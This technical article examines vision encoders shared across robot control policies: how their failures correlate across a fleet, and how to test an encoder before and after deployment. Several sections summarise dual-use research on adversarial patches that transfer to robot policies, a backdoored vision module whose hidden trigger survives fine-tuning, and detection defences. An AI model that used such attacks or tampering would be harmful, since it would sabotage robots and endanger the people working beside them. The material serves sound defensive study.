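An auditor can check whether a difference could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels among comparable trials many times and recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same procedure would work for the colours in RoboView-Bias, where five runs per variation left π0's result unclear. Hundt and colleagues warn that a robot that shows no significant differences on their test isn't necessarily ready for use, because the test covers only a few groups, commands and situations.

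## Weaknesses shared by robots that use the same vision model

Unrelated companies can build robots on the same downloaded encoder. SmolVLA, OpenVLA and GR00T N1, for example, all contain a version of SigLIP. If an encoder gives a glass door almost the same features as an open doorway, every robot that uses it unchanged will have trouble telling the two apart. The robots' failures are then correlated, so when one robot fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

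### A hundred robots and one winter sun

Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, one robot fails per day on average. Ten or more fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. The chance that all 100 fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, effectively zero.

Now suppose that all 100 robots use the same frozen encoder, and that the only cause of failure is low sun through the loading doors, which hides the edges of the boxes on 1% of days. Each robot still fails on 1% of days, and the fleet still averages one failure per day, but now all 100 robots stop at the same time, three or four times a year.

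Most fleets would fall between these extremes. If N robots each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day is

σ = √( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

For this warehouse, σ is about 1 when ρ = 0, 3.3 when ρ = 0.1, and 10 when ρ = 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes bad days much worse, and this can't be seen from the average failure rate.

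Correlated failures also undermine the usual precautions. If five employees can each take over from one robot, they can cover all the independent failures except on about one day in 1,900, but when the sun stops all 100 robots, 95 are left without help. A second robot that checks the first reduces undetected errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce them if both make the same error. A monitor that shares the robot's encoder has a similar problem. Testing 100 robots for a day without a failure may show only that they work when the sun isn't shining through the doors.

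### The argument about homogenisation

Research on foundation models, large pretrained models that others adapt to their own purposes, has raised the general concern that a shared model spreads its flaws. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a flaw in such a model to a faulty part used in many cars or aircraft. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI supply chains, in which one flawed model can affect many products. The comparison to a faulty part fits a frozen encoder especially well because it goes into every robot unchanged.

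Some of this research concerns decisions about people and applies only partly to robots. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can make worse choices overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each employer alone. Robots at separate tables don't choose from a common pool of applicants, so the proof doesn't cover them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects a quick analogy with crops vulnerable to the same disease and questions whether a shared algorithm makes some people more likely to lose out everywhere. However, a robot fleet is more like a crop than hiring is, because its owner needs some of the robots to keep working.

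*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether image classifiers that share a component also share failures. It used the ratio between how often all the models fail on the same input and how often they would if their failures were independent. For example, if two classifiers each fail on 10% of images, they would both fail on 1% if their failures were independent. If both actually fail on 3%, the ratio is 3.

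In one study, classifiers trained to detect earrings or necklaces in celebrity photographs shared more failures when they used a frozen CLIP encoder than when they used a fine-tuned one. But classifiers trained from scratch, with no pretrained encoder in common, shared the most failures. The researchers suspect that these had all learned the peculiarities of the same photo collection. Robots trained on the same demonstrations could likewise fail together even if their encoders differ.

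Deliberate attacks can also be used to measure shared weakness. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different altered inputs it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models. Groups of digit classifiers with more varied designs and training took more altered inputs to defeat. When the classifiers learned from the labels of a single teacher model, the number fell, but each classifier was about as hard to defeat as before, so testing each one separately would have missed the change.

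No published study appears to have measured how strongly failures correlate across robots that share a frozen encoder. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) includes a timeline of successes, failures and system errors for each robot in a 96-robot training run, which is the kind of record such a study would need. Anyone who calculated the correlation from such a record would still have to separate the encoder's effect from that of the shared training data, software and surroundings.

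### Weaknesses inherited from a public model

The best evidence that robot policies inherit weaknesses comes from adversarial patches, which are small patterns designed to disrupt a vision model when they appear in an image. (They are unrelated to the patches into which an encoder divides an image.)

Research on other vision tasks suggested that robots using the same vision model might share weaknesses. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), attacks designed using only the public CLIP model disrupted 20 models built on it, across four types of task. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used DINOv2 with separately trained layers for labelling images and outlining objects. Images altered to disturb DINOv2's features disrupted both tasks, whereas an attack on one task often left the other unaffected.

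Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested whether robot policies inherit such weaknesses too. They designed patches using only a public vision-language model, then placed them in the camera view of simulated robots whose policies came from that model. Because any patch hides part of the scene, they also tested blank grey and random-noise patches. The table shows average success rates on LIBERO.

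| Policy | Public model | No patch | Blank patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, more than half of the loss also occurred with a blank or random patch. The designed patch increased the loss by 15 percentage points for OpenVLA and 22 for UniVLA, compared with the more harmful of those two patches.

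This extra effect depended on which public model was used to design the patches. OpenVLA succeeded in 43.8% of episodes with patches designed on a model that shares its language model but has a different vision encoder. It succeeded in 48.7% with patches designed on PaliGemma, about the same as with a blank patch. Much of the inherited weakness therefore seems to come from the vision encoder.

OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned its encoder, so training on robot data did not remove the weakness. The researchers did not compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same policy, so the result doesn't show whether frozen encoders are more vulnerable. A frozen encoder could be easier to disrupt because it stays identical to the public one, but nobody appears to have tested this on robots.

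Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance to extensive retraining of its vision-language model and to its flow-matching head. But blank and random patches barely affected π0.5 either, so it may simply cope well when something hides part of the scene. The study used simulation and still photographs, not physical robots.

Weaknesses can also carry over from one robot policy to another. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (*VLA-Hijack*, 2026) designed a patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it in simulation on 11 other policies. On average, these policies failed in 61.6% of episodes with the patch, compared with 15.1% with random noise. The other versions of OpenVLA failed almost every time, those of UniVLA in 25% to 100% of episodes, and those of CronusVLA in only 12% to 28%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the rest of the policy.

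### Checking the camera against the joints

The patch in *VLA-Hijack* interferes with how a policy locates the robot's own arm in the image. The robot's joint readings also show where the arm is, and they don't depend on the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses these readings to detect attacks.

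Their system first calculates where the arm should appear, using the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position. It then finds the parts of the image whose features resemble the arm more than the background. The mismatch between the two is

D = √( Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ² )

where wᵢ is the share of the arm-like evidence in square i of the image and dᵢ is the distance from that square to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the evidence lies on the arm, D is zero. If 10% of it lies ten squares away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 squares. When D exceeds a threshold, the system hides the squares that contribute most to the mismatch from the rest of the encoder.

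On a real WidowX arm, a fine-tuned OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 normal trials. With an adversarial patch in view, it succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and 16 of 20 with it. The defence detected the patch in all 20 trials in which it was used.

A check like this is useful only if it can distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the scene. In simulations with new lighting and backgrounds, its AUROC was between 0.905 and 1. AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. At ten images per second, a 1% rate would average one false alarm every ten seconds. But false alarms did little harm in the simulated tasks, because the defence changed the success rate in normal scenes by at most three percentage points.

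Wang and colleagues also tested patches designed to evade the check, and these either remained detectable or lost most of their effect. However, the check can miss an attack that changes how the policy perceives the object but not how it perceives the arm. It would also miss the glass door or a misleading printed label, because neither changes the arm's features. The check also needs a calibrated camera that can see the arm.

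### One repair for several policies

Sharing an encoder also has an advantage, because a repair developed for one robot may protect others. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoders of two policies to resist adversarial patches, then added a combination of the resulting weight changes to the encoders of two policies for other tasks. With patches in both camera views, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 95.4% for one policy and from 10.0% to 79.4% for the other, with almost no loss in normal scenes.

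The method relies on encoders that started from the same weights. It helped less when the researchers designed new patches against the repaired policies. Those policies then succeeded in 81.2% and 46.6% of episodes. In trials on a real arm, the repair raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%. A supplier could distribute a similar repair for a frozen encoder, but it would change the features, so engineers would have to retest every policy head that uses them.

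### Tampered encoders

An attacker could also build a weakness into an encoder before others download it. *BadVLA* (2025) describes policies with a tampered vision module that succeeded in about 96% of ordinary simulated trials but almost never when a particular cue was in view. Later fine-tuning did not remove the effect. A company could train a new policy head on such an encoder, see good test results, and install the hidden fault in every robot it sells. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots built on foundation models, lists tampering with published model files as a risk.

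### Updates that change the features

Ordinary software changes can also disrupt a policy. The policy head learned to interpret the features of one particular encoder. If the supplier replaces the encoder's weights without renaming the file, the same feature values can represent something else. In the earlier lamp example, a shift of 0.1 in one feature moved the gripper by 1 cm at one table. An update can cause such a shift in every frame on every robot.

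The features can also change when the weights stay the same, because software decodes, crops and resizes each image before the encoder receives it. *SysNoise* (2023) found that different libraries decode the same image file into different pixel values, and that vision models lose accuracy when the library differs from the one used in training. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that leaving out a cropping step changed the accuracy of image classifiers by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points.

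The same omission could make a robot misjudge the positions of objects in view. Suppose the training software kept the central 87.5% of the image's width and enlarged it. If the robot's software skips this step, objects appear closer to the centre, so a cup 20 cm from the centre produces the same features as a cup at 17.5 cm did in the demonstrations. A policy that relies on this camera would miss the cup by 2.5 cm.

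Engineers also store a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on the robot's computer. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) tested several levels of precision on a real Franka arm, with 50 trials per condition. The 8-bit versions had success rates within six percentage points of the 16-bit originals, but 3-bit weights reduced success substantially. With 4-bit weights, also reducing the network's intermediate results to 8 bits lowered success by a further 18 to 40 percentage points.

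Simulation can completely miss the damage caused by low precision. In *Quantize by Doing* (2026), a low-precision version of π0.5 succeeded in 98.5% of simulated trials. On a real arm, the full-precision version picked up a cube in all six trials, while the low-precision version failed all six because it never sent the command to close the gripper. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Another policy, X-VLA, did no worse at low precision, succeeding in 13 of 30 trials compared with 11 at full precision.

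*QVLA* (2026) found that low-precision policies mostly fail when they first grasp an object, make contact or put the object down, and that the gripper can overshoot. In *DyQ-VLA* (2026), errors in rotation accumulated over the task. Lower precision doesn't necessarily make a robot react faster. *LoopQ* (2026) measured low-precision policies that needed a half to a third of the memory but took 6% to 58% longer to run. All these studies tested complete policies, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the encoder.

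### Fixed versions, checksums and retesting

Fixing the version means keeping the robot's weights, image software and settings the same until engineers deliberately change them. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Retesting means running the complete policy on the robot again after a change.

| Risk | Fixed version | Checksum of the weights | Retesting |
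|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the weights | Keeps the old weights in use | Detects the replacement | Shows whether the policy works with the new weights |
| Someone alters the file after its release | Helps only if the stored copy is the original | Detects the change if the original code is trustworthy | Can miss a hidden fault |
| Someone tampers with the encoder before its release | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, because the code matches | Can miss a hidden fault |
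| Image preprocessing changes | Prevents it if the record includes the image software and settings | Doesn't help | Detects large effects |
| Numerical precision changes | Prevents it if the record includes the precision settings | Detects it only if the stored file changes | Detects large effects, but only on the real robot in some cases |
| The original encoder has a blind spot | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps only if the tests include the relevant condition |

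The record also has to cover settings outside the encoder, such as how many actions the robot carries out per image. In *VLAQuantBench*, some policies did worse when this number was mistakenly set to 50 instead of ten. A checksum of the weights would not have revealed the mistake. Engineers can catch many accidental changes to the encoder or the image software by storing a few hundred test images with their original features, then recalculating the features after every update and comparing the two sets.

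A company with 100 robots can also limit how many fail together by updating five first and waiting before updating the other 95, or by using a different encoder in half of the fleet. If the second encoder is worse, using it increases the average number of failures. For example, if robots with that encoder fail on 2% of days instead of 1%, the fleet averages 1.5 failures a day instead of one. However, a condition that makes only one of the encoders fail still leaves 50 robots working.

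## Testing a vision model before a policy is trained on it

The surest way to compare encoders is to train a robot policy on each one, but this is slow. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) report in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* that on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, training and testing one policy with a small encoder takes about 30 hours, while testing the encoder alone takes about four minutes. Encoder tests need only recorded images. They can justify rejecting an encoder, but a robot built on an encoder that passes may still be dangerous.

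### Recovering positions from features

A gripper can't reach a cup reliably if the features don't encode where the cup is. To check whether they do, engineers collect images with known object and robot positions, run them through the frozen encoder, and train a probe to predict the positions from the features. They then measure the probe's error on images that weren't used to train it.

The probe's error needs a baseline. If the cup is always within 2 cm of the same spot, a probe that outputs that spot for every image is never more than 2 cm off. Training the same probe on blank images shows how accurate it can be without visual information.

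Dong and colleagues took the true positions from a simulator. For each object, they averaged the features of the patches inside a box around it, and a single linear layer predicted its position, orientation, size and material. Another linear layer used the average over the whole image to predict the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the gripper's position. If r is an encoder's accuracy on one of these quantities, its score for that quantity is

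(r − r_worst) / (r_best − r_worst)

where r_best and r_worst are the accuracies of the best and worst encoders in the comparison. The encoder's final score is the average over all quantities. Suppose three encoders have mean squared position errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm². They score 1, 0.5 and 0. Errors of 100, 200 and 300 cm² would give the same scores, so the method ranks encoders without showing whether any of them is accurate enough. The probe also receives the box around each object, so the test doesn't check whether a policy could find the object in clutter.

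The researchers compared these scores with the success rates of policies built on nine frozen encoders and trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives the correlations for these scores and for a segmentation test.

| Simulated environment | Recovering positions and other properties | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| RoboCasa (household tasks) | 0.76 | 0.53 |
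| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.04 |

Burns and colleagues had found that segmentation was the best predictor, but they scored the encoder's own attention and tested policies in altered scenes, so the two results don't directly conflict.

The MetaWorld correlation of 0.69 is based on only nine encoders, so its 95% confidence interval (by Fisher's method) is wide, from 0.05 to 0.93. The average score can also be misleading. On the WidowX tasks, MAE scored high because it was the best encoder at recovering object position and size, but success there depended more on orientation and the gripper's position, and its policy did worse than expected from its score.

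Dong and colleagues tested five of the encoders on a real xArm6 arm, which had to put a carrot on a plate and stack cubes. Simulator scores correlated with real success at 0.71. With only five encoders, the confidence interval runs from −0.46 to 0.98, so this result alone doesn't establish that the scores predict success on real robots. When they estimated the positions from real images instead of taking them from the simulator, the correlation was 0.53.

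### Probes under changed conditions

An encoder's features may indicate a cup's position in ordinary light but not under a new lamp. An early study showed that a probe has to be tested under the changed conditions too. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 small encoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. They then froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube.

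The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of those. When the researchers tested the reaching policies on the other four, ordinary probe accuracy helped predict which policies would do well. It was no longer a reliable predictor when the colours were also new to the encoders.

A different score worked in both cases. The researchers trained a small network to predict the cube and joint positions from images with some colours, then measured its error on images with other colours. Encoders with low error under a given change tended to support policies that coped with that change. The correlations were weaker for pushing, the harder task.

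The result also held on a real robot finger. Among 960 policies trained only in simulation, those whose encoders did well on real images in the probe test tended to be better at reaching a real red cube. The researchers then chose 50 policies with high scores and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This second trial included no low-scoring policies for comparison, and an error of 5 cm would ruin most grasps.

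These encoders summarised each image in ten numbers and were trained on images of the same robot, so the correlations may not hold for CLIP or DINOv2. Engineers can still use the same procedure with those models, training a probe on images taken under the usual lamp and testing it on images with shadows or a new tablecloth.

### Predicting the demonstrator's movements

Positions matter only if the task depends on them, so some tests, such as Chen and colleagues' probe, predict actions directly. But a higher R² doesn't always mean a better policy. In *La-JEPA* (2026), which also used frozen encoders, training the policy to predict future features raised its success rate but lowered the R² of an action probe.

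The widest comparison so far is *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It tests 20 frozen encoders with the same policy head design on two simulated benchmarks: RoboTwin, where two arms work at a table, and a version of RoboCasa with a humanoid in a kitchen. For the action test, a probe receives two images from a demonstration, 16 steps apart, and predicts the movement commanded between them.

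On RoboTwin, the probe's error had a rank correlation of −0.75 with policy success among 17 vision encoders, so encoders with lower errors generally supported better policies. On RoboCasa, the correlations were −0.38 and −0.47, too weak to distinguish from chance. Liang and colleagues also checked what would happen if engineers trained policies only on the five encoders with the lowest probe errors.

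| Simulated tasks | Best of all encoders | Best of the five chosen by the probe | Expected best of five chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 53.7% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| RoboCasa, one policy for all tasks | 35.4% | 31.2% | 32.2% |
| RoboCasa, one policy per task | 43.2% | 32.6% | 36.3% |

The probe worked well on RoboTwin, but on RoboCasa it rejected the best encoder and did worse than a random choice.

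Another test needs no training. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) take each recording in a robot dataset and find the ten others with the most similar image and text features and the ten with the most similar arm movements. If three recordings appear in both lists, the overlap is 0.3. They computed a normalised version of this overlap for eight vision-language models before any robot training, and it had a correlation of 0.68 with the success of the policies later built from those models. The models' scores at answering questions about images had a correlation of −0.15 with policy success. Across five finished policies on real robots, the correlation between normalised overlap and success was 0.83. They also found a positive correlation for policies trained on frozen encoders with few demonstrations.

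### Comparing a new lamp with a moved cup

The features should change a lot when the robot needs to act differently and little when it doesn't. A harmless change, by the definition in *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), alters the image but leaves the state of the task and the correctness of the demonstrated action as they were. Let o be the original image, o_h the same scene after a harmless change, and o_m the scene after a change that matters. The two feature distances give a ratio:

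ρ = ‖f(o_h) − f(o)‖ / ‖f(o_m) − f(o)‖

Suppose a new lamp shifts encoder A's features by 0.30, and moving the cup 1 cm shifts them by 0.10. The ratio of the lamp's effect to the cup's is 3. With encoder B, the same lamp shifts the features by 4 and the same cup movement shifts them by 16, so the ratio is 0.25. B's distances are larger only because its features are on a larger scale, and the ratio cancels the scale out.

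The ratio also limits what can be guaranteed for any policy head, because the sensitivity bound is at least ρ times the movement the head must be able to make. For a movement of 1 cm, the bound is at least 3 cm with encoder A and at least 2.5 mm with encoder B.

The ratio depends on the task. If encoder A's features differ by only 0.01 between a gripper just above a glass and one touching it, as in the earlier example, the same lamp gives a ratio of 30. Engineers should therefore calculate the ratio using the smallest change that requires a different action, and look at the worst ratios as well as the average.

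An encoder that returned the same features for every image would get a perfect result on a test that measured only how far harmless changes move the features. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) avoids this by dividing the shift by the average distance between different scenes. It applies the measure to the internal states of policies that learned from different vision models. Policies that learned from V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video, shifted least under all seven changes tested. But different scenes are usually easy to tell apart, so the ratio can be small even when a harmless change could still make the policy fail. If the features of different scenes are 1.5 apart on average with encoder A, the lamp's ratio falls from 3 to 0.2, although the gripper may still miss the cup by 3 cm.

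*SeGo-WAM* (2026) includes a related check, state retrieval, for images altered by coloured light or fog. The check compares each altered image with the unaltered image whose features are most similar, to see whether both show the same state of the task.

Distance also doesn't show the direction in which the features moved. *Copper-Policy* (2026) describes a learned representation in which only 14% of the squared change caused by visual disturbances lay in the main directions in which the features normally change between frames. Without one part of the training, the share was 81%. If the lamp moves the features by 0.30, these shares correspond to movements of about 0.11 and 0.27 along those directions. If the features move by 0.10 for each centimetre the cup moves, a head that uses only those directions could react to the lamp as if the cup had moved about 1.1 cm in the first case and 2.7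 cm in the second.

No published study appears to have established a ratio below which a robot is safe. The ratio is most useful for comparing encoders on the same pairs of images and for finding changes worth testing on the robot.

### DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP on a real robot

Engineers might expect to skip these tests by choosing the newest encoder or the one with the best published scores. Liang and colleagues tested three encoders on a real two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations and 100 trials per task, for a total of 300 trials per encoder.

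| Encoder | Put a cube in a drawer | Put two cubes on a plate | Grasp a stick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (2023) | 42% | 31% | 76% | 49.67% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 32% | 27% | 64% | 41.00% |
| CLIP (2021) | 17% | 11% | 23% | 17.00% |

The newer DINOv3 did worse than DINOv2 on every task. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 1 to 17 percentage points, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs. In simulation, three training runs with DINOv2 gave success rates between 28.2% and 32.3%.

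The paper doesn't specify whether the encoders were frozen in the real trials. They were frozen in the main simulated comparison, where the three encoders ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. Fine-tuning could change that order. When the researchers trained a separate policy for each RoboCasa task, DINOv2 scored higher than DINOv3 with frozen encoders (37.3% to 32.5%) but lower after fine-tuning (39.7% to 41.9%).

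Choosing an encoder by its published vision scores would have led to the wrong choice. DINOv3 outlines objects in photographs more accurately than DINOv2 at each size compared, yet policies built on frozen DINOv3 features succeeded less often on both benchmarks. Across the encoders with published scores, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.07 with success on RoboCasa and 0.38 with success on RoboTwin, and neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

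How a policy receives the features can matter more than which of two good encoders it uses. On RoboCasa, success fell from 32.3% to 9.9% when DINOv2's patch vectors were replaced with their average. Testing on averaged features could therefore lead evaluators to approve an encoder for a policy that needs the separate patch vectors, or to reject one whose useful detail is lost in averaging.

### The same encoders in a larger policy

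A ranking of vision encoders for one policy may not hold for another. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) replaced the vision encoders of SmolVLA and the larger π0.5 with four others. They froze everything except a small layer connecting the new encoder to the rest of the policy, and measured the squared error in predicting demonstrated actions on two sets of LIBERO tasks.

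| Frozen encoder | SmolVLA, spatial tasks | SmolVLA, object tasks | π0.5, spatial tasks | π0.5, object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was best with SmolVLA on both sets of tasks. With π0.5, DINOv2 was slightly better on the spatial tasks, and the top three performed almost equally on the object tasks. RepViT was worst in every case. So a test on the small policy could rule out RepViT for the larger one but couldn't reliably choose among the others.

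The reversal is weakly supported. DINOv2's lead over SigLIP with π0.5 was smaller than the variation between training runs. Zeng and She also scrambled the pixels of every image, which destroys the layout but keeps the colours. Scrambling raised SigLIP's error by only 4% on the π0.5 spatial tasks, so those tasks hardly depended on where things were. With SmolVLA, it raised the error by about 50%.

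The connecting layer also had a large effect. When the researchers connected each policy's original encoder through their new layer, the error rose by about half with SmolVLA and fell by about half with π0.5. These changes are far larger than the gap between SigLIP and DINOv2. The study measured only prediction error because neither policy could complete the tasks in simulation.

*Patch Policy* (2026), by contrast, reports that frozen encoders ranked in nearly the same order across several policy designs on a given task, with DINOv2 and WebSSL the best overall. The difference may arise because those policies were trained on each encoder's features, whereas Zeng and She attached new encoders to finished policies through one layer. Even with the same policy design, however, encoder rankings on RoboCasa and RoboTwin agreed only moderately in *HIVE-Bench*, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

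### Grounds for rejecting an encoder

No policy head can compensate when a frozen encoder gives the same features to two images that need different actions, as in the earlier example of the cup's handle, so finding such a pair is the strongest reason to reject the encoder.

A high probe error is weaker evidence, because a simple probe can miss information that a larger network could use. Before rejecting the encoder, engineers can try a larger probe, use features from an earlier layer, and keep the patches separate. They also need to decide whether the encoder will stay frozen, since fine-tuning can improve results. In *HIVE-Bench*, it raised the success rate of VGGT-Ω, an encoder pretrained to reconstruct 3D scenes, from 50% to 76% on RoboTwin. Accepting an unsafe encoder is a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one, because it can lead to injuries and not just lower performance.

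A good test result shows that information is available, but the policy may not use it. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) could predict whether an attempt would succeed from the internal features of a trained π0.5. The policy made poor use of this information by itself. When they used a probe to choose among several movements that π0.5 proposed, success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, with no change to the policy's weights.

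Average accuracy can also hide rare, large errors. Suppose a probe misplaces a cup by 2 mm in 990 images and by 10 cm in the other ten. Its average error is about 3 mm, which may be precise enough for many grasps. But at ten images per second, a robot would receive a bad image about every ten seconds, and a single one could send the gripper into a person's hand beside the cup.

Test images usually come from demonstrations, so they rarely show the situations a policy reaches after a mistake, such as knocking over a cup.

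## Testing the complete policy before deployment

Engineers have to run the complete policy to find out what a robot does after it knocks over a cup. They can run it in a physics simulator, in video generated by another model, or on the robot itself. Simulators allow thousands of trials, but their images and contact forces are approximate. Real trials are slow, and some would be too dangerous to run with a person nearby.

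### Ten thousand versions of forty tasks

A perturbation benchmark repeats familiar tasks with something changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 40 simulated LIBERO tasks into 10,030 variants. Each variant changes the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. The camera changes include moving the scene camera up to twice as far away and turning it by 2° to 10°. The researchers sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by how well four existing policies performed on them, so a level 5 change isn't necessarily a large physical change.

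Two papers used the benchmark and got very different results for lighting. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao et al., 2026) tested six publicly released policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested its own policy, trained only on the original LIBERO tasks.

| What changes | Average success of the six policies | Success of Leap-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 58.3% | 77.2% |
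| Arm's starting position | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Object layout | 80.0% | 67.7% |
| Image quality | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Background | 87.8% | 55.6% |
| Lighting | 95.4% | 53.5% |

The 53.5% figure covers all the lighting variants, from mild to extreme. On the unaltered tasks, the six policies succeeded 97% to 98% of the time, and Leap-VLA 96%.

The pattern across the six policies has a geometric explanation. Moving the camera changes where a cup appears in the image, while changing the lamp does not. If a camera 1 m from the table turns by 5°, its view of the table shifts by about 9 cm. A policy head that has learned to convert image positions into arm movements can then miss by a similar distance.

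Leap-VLA has the opposite weakness. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy relies on geometry and motion but has adapted too closely to the colours and brightness of its training scenes. A small, frozen encoder supplies it with new visual detail at every step. They pretrained this encoder on robot video to reconstruct hidden parts of the image and to estimate movement and depth. The result can't be attributed to freezing, because Leap-VLA also contains a larger vision-language model, which its developers freeze or train depending on the task. It does show that a mild average effect of lighting across policies is a poor guide to how lighting will affect the next one.

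A wrist camera can also hide a policy's weakness in handling changes to the scene camera's images. LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so a policy can fall back on its wrist camera. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA. The version with both cameras succeeded in 56.4% of the camera variants, while the version with only the scene camera succeeded in 10.4%. Success under new lighting was also higher with both cameras, at 88.7% compared with 76.8%. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera, three policies that had coped well with new lighting still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. A high lighting score may therefore come more from the wrist camera than from features that resist changes in light.

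In its starting-position category, LIBERO-Plus changes only the arm's initial joint angles, but both 2026 papers describe the category as a change to the robot's appearance or body. A low score means that the policy performs badly from an unfamiliar starting pose, which may have little to do with its encoder.

Success on the original tasks did not predict success on the variants. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest of six policies on the original tasks but fell to 73.9% on the non-language variants. π0.5 scored lowest on the original tasks but highest on the variants, at 85.3%. The rank correlation across the six policies was −0.37, but six are too few to show a real negative relationship. Wang and colleagues consider only three of the six results, including those for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, reliable enough for strict comparison. Those three differed by 1.4 percentage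 points on the original tasks and by 14.6 on the variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar drop for another policy, ABot-M0, from 96.8% to 80.0%.

Changes also interact. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per combination, and the policy consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves a policy with 90% of its normal success rate and another leaves it with 60%, independent effects would leave it with 54% under both.

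Teams can also train a policy on the kinds of variation the benchmark tests, but the benchmark then no longer measures how the policy handles changes nobody anticipated. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with similar variations. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions.

### Why LIBERO-MOR reports larger losses

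*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on the same 40 tasks and found losses of 34 to 45 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 62.7% in that study, but only from 96.5% to 85.3% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*.

The main reason is that the two benchmarks average over different problems. LIBERO-MOR has 22 perturbations at three strengths each, and only ten of them affect vision. The others include late commands, missing joint readings and irrelevant sentences in the instruction. Covering 10% to 40% of the image did the most damage, cutting the policies' success to a third of normal on average. Errors of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15° in the gripper's reported pose did the second most damage, and no change to the encoder would correct those.

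The ranking of the policies changed here too. AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT on the original tasks (95.0% vs. 94.0%) but clearly worse on the altered ones (49.7% vs. 58.3%). Some policies also failed almost completely under particular changes, which the averages don't show. Adding one irrelevant sentence cut OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero, while most of the other policies kept at least 60% of theirs. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success with 5 pixels of motion blur, 36% with 9 pixels and 0.5% with 15.

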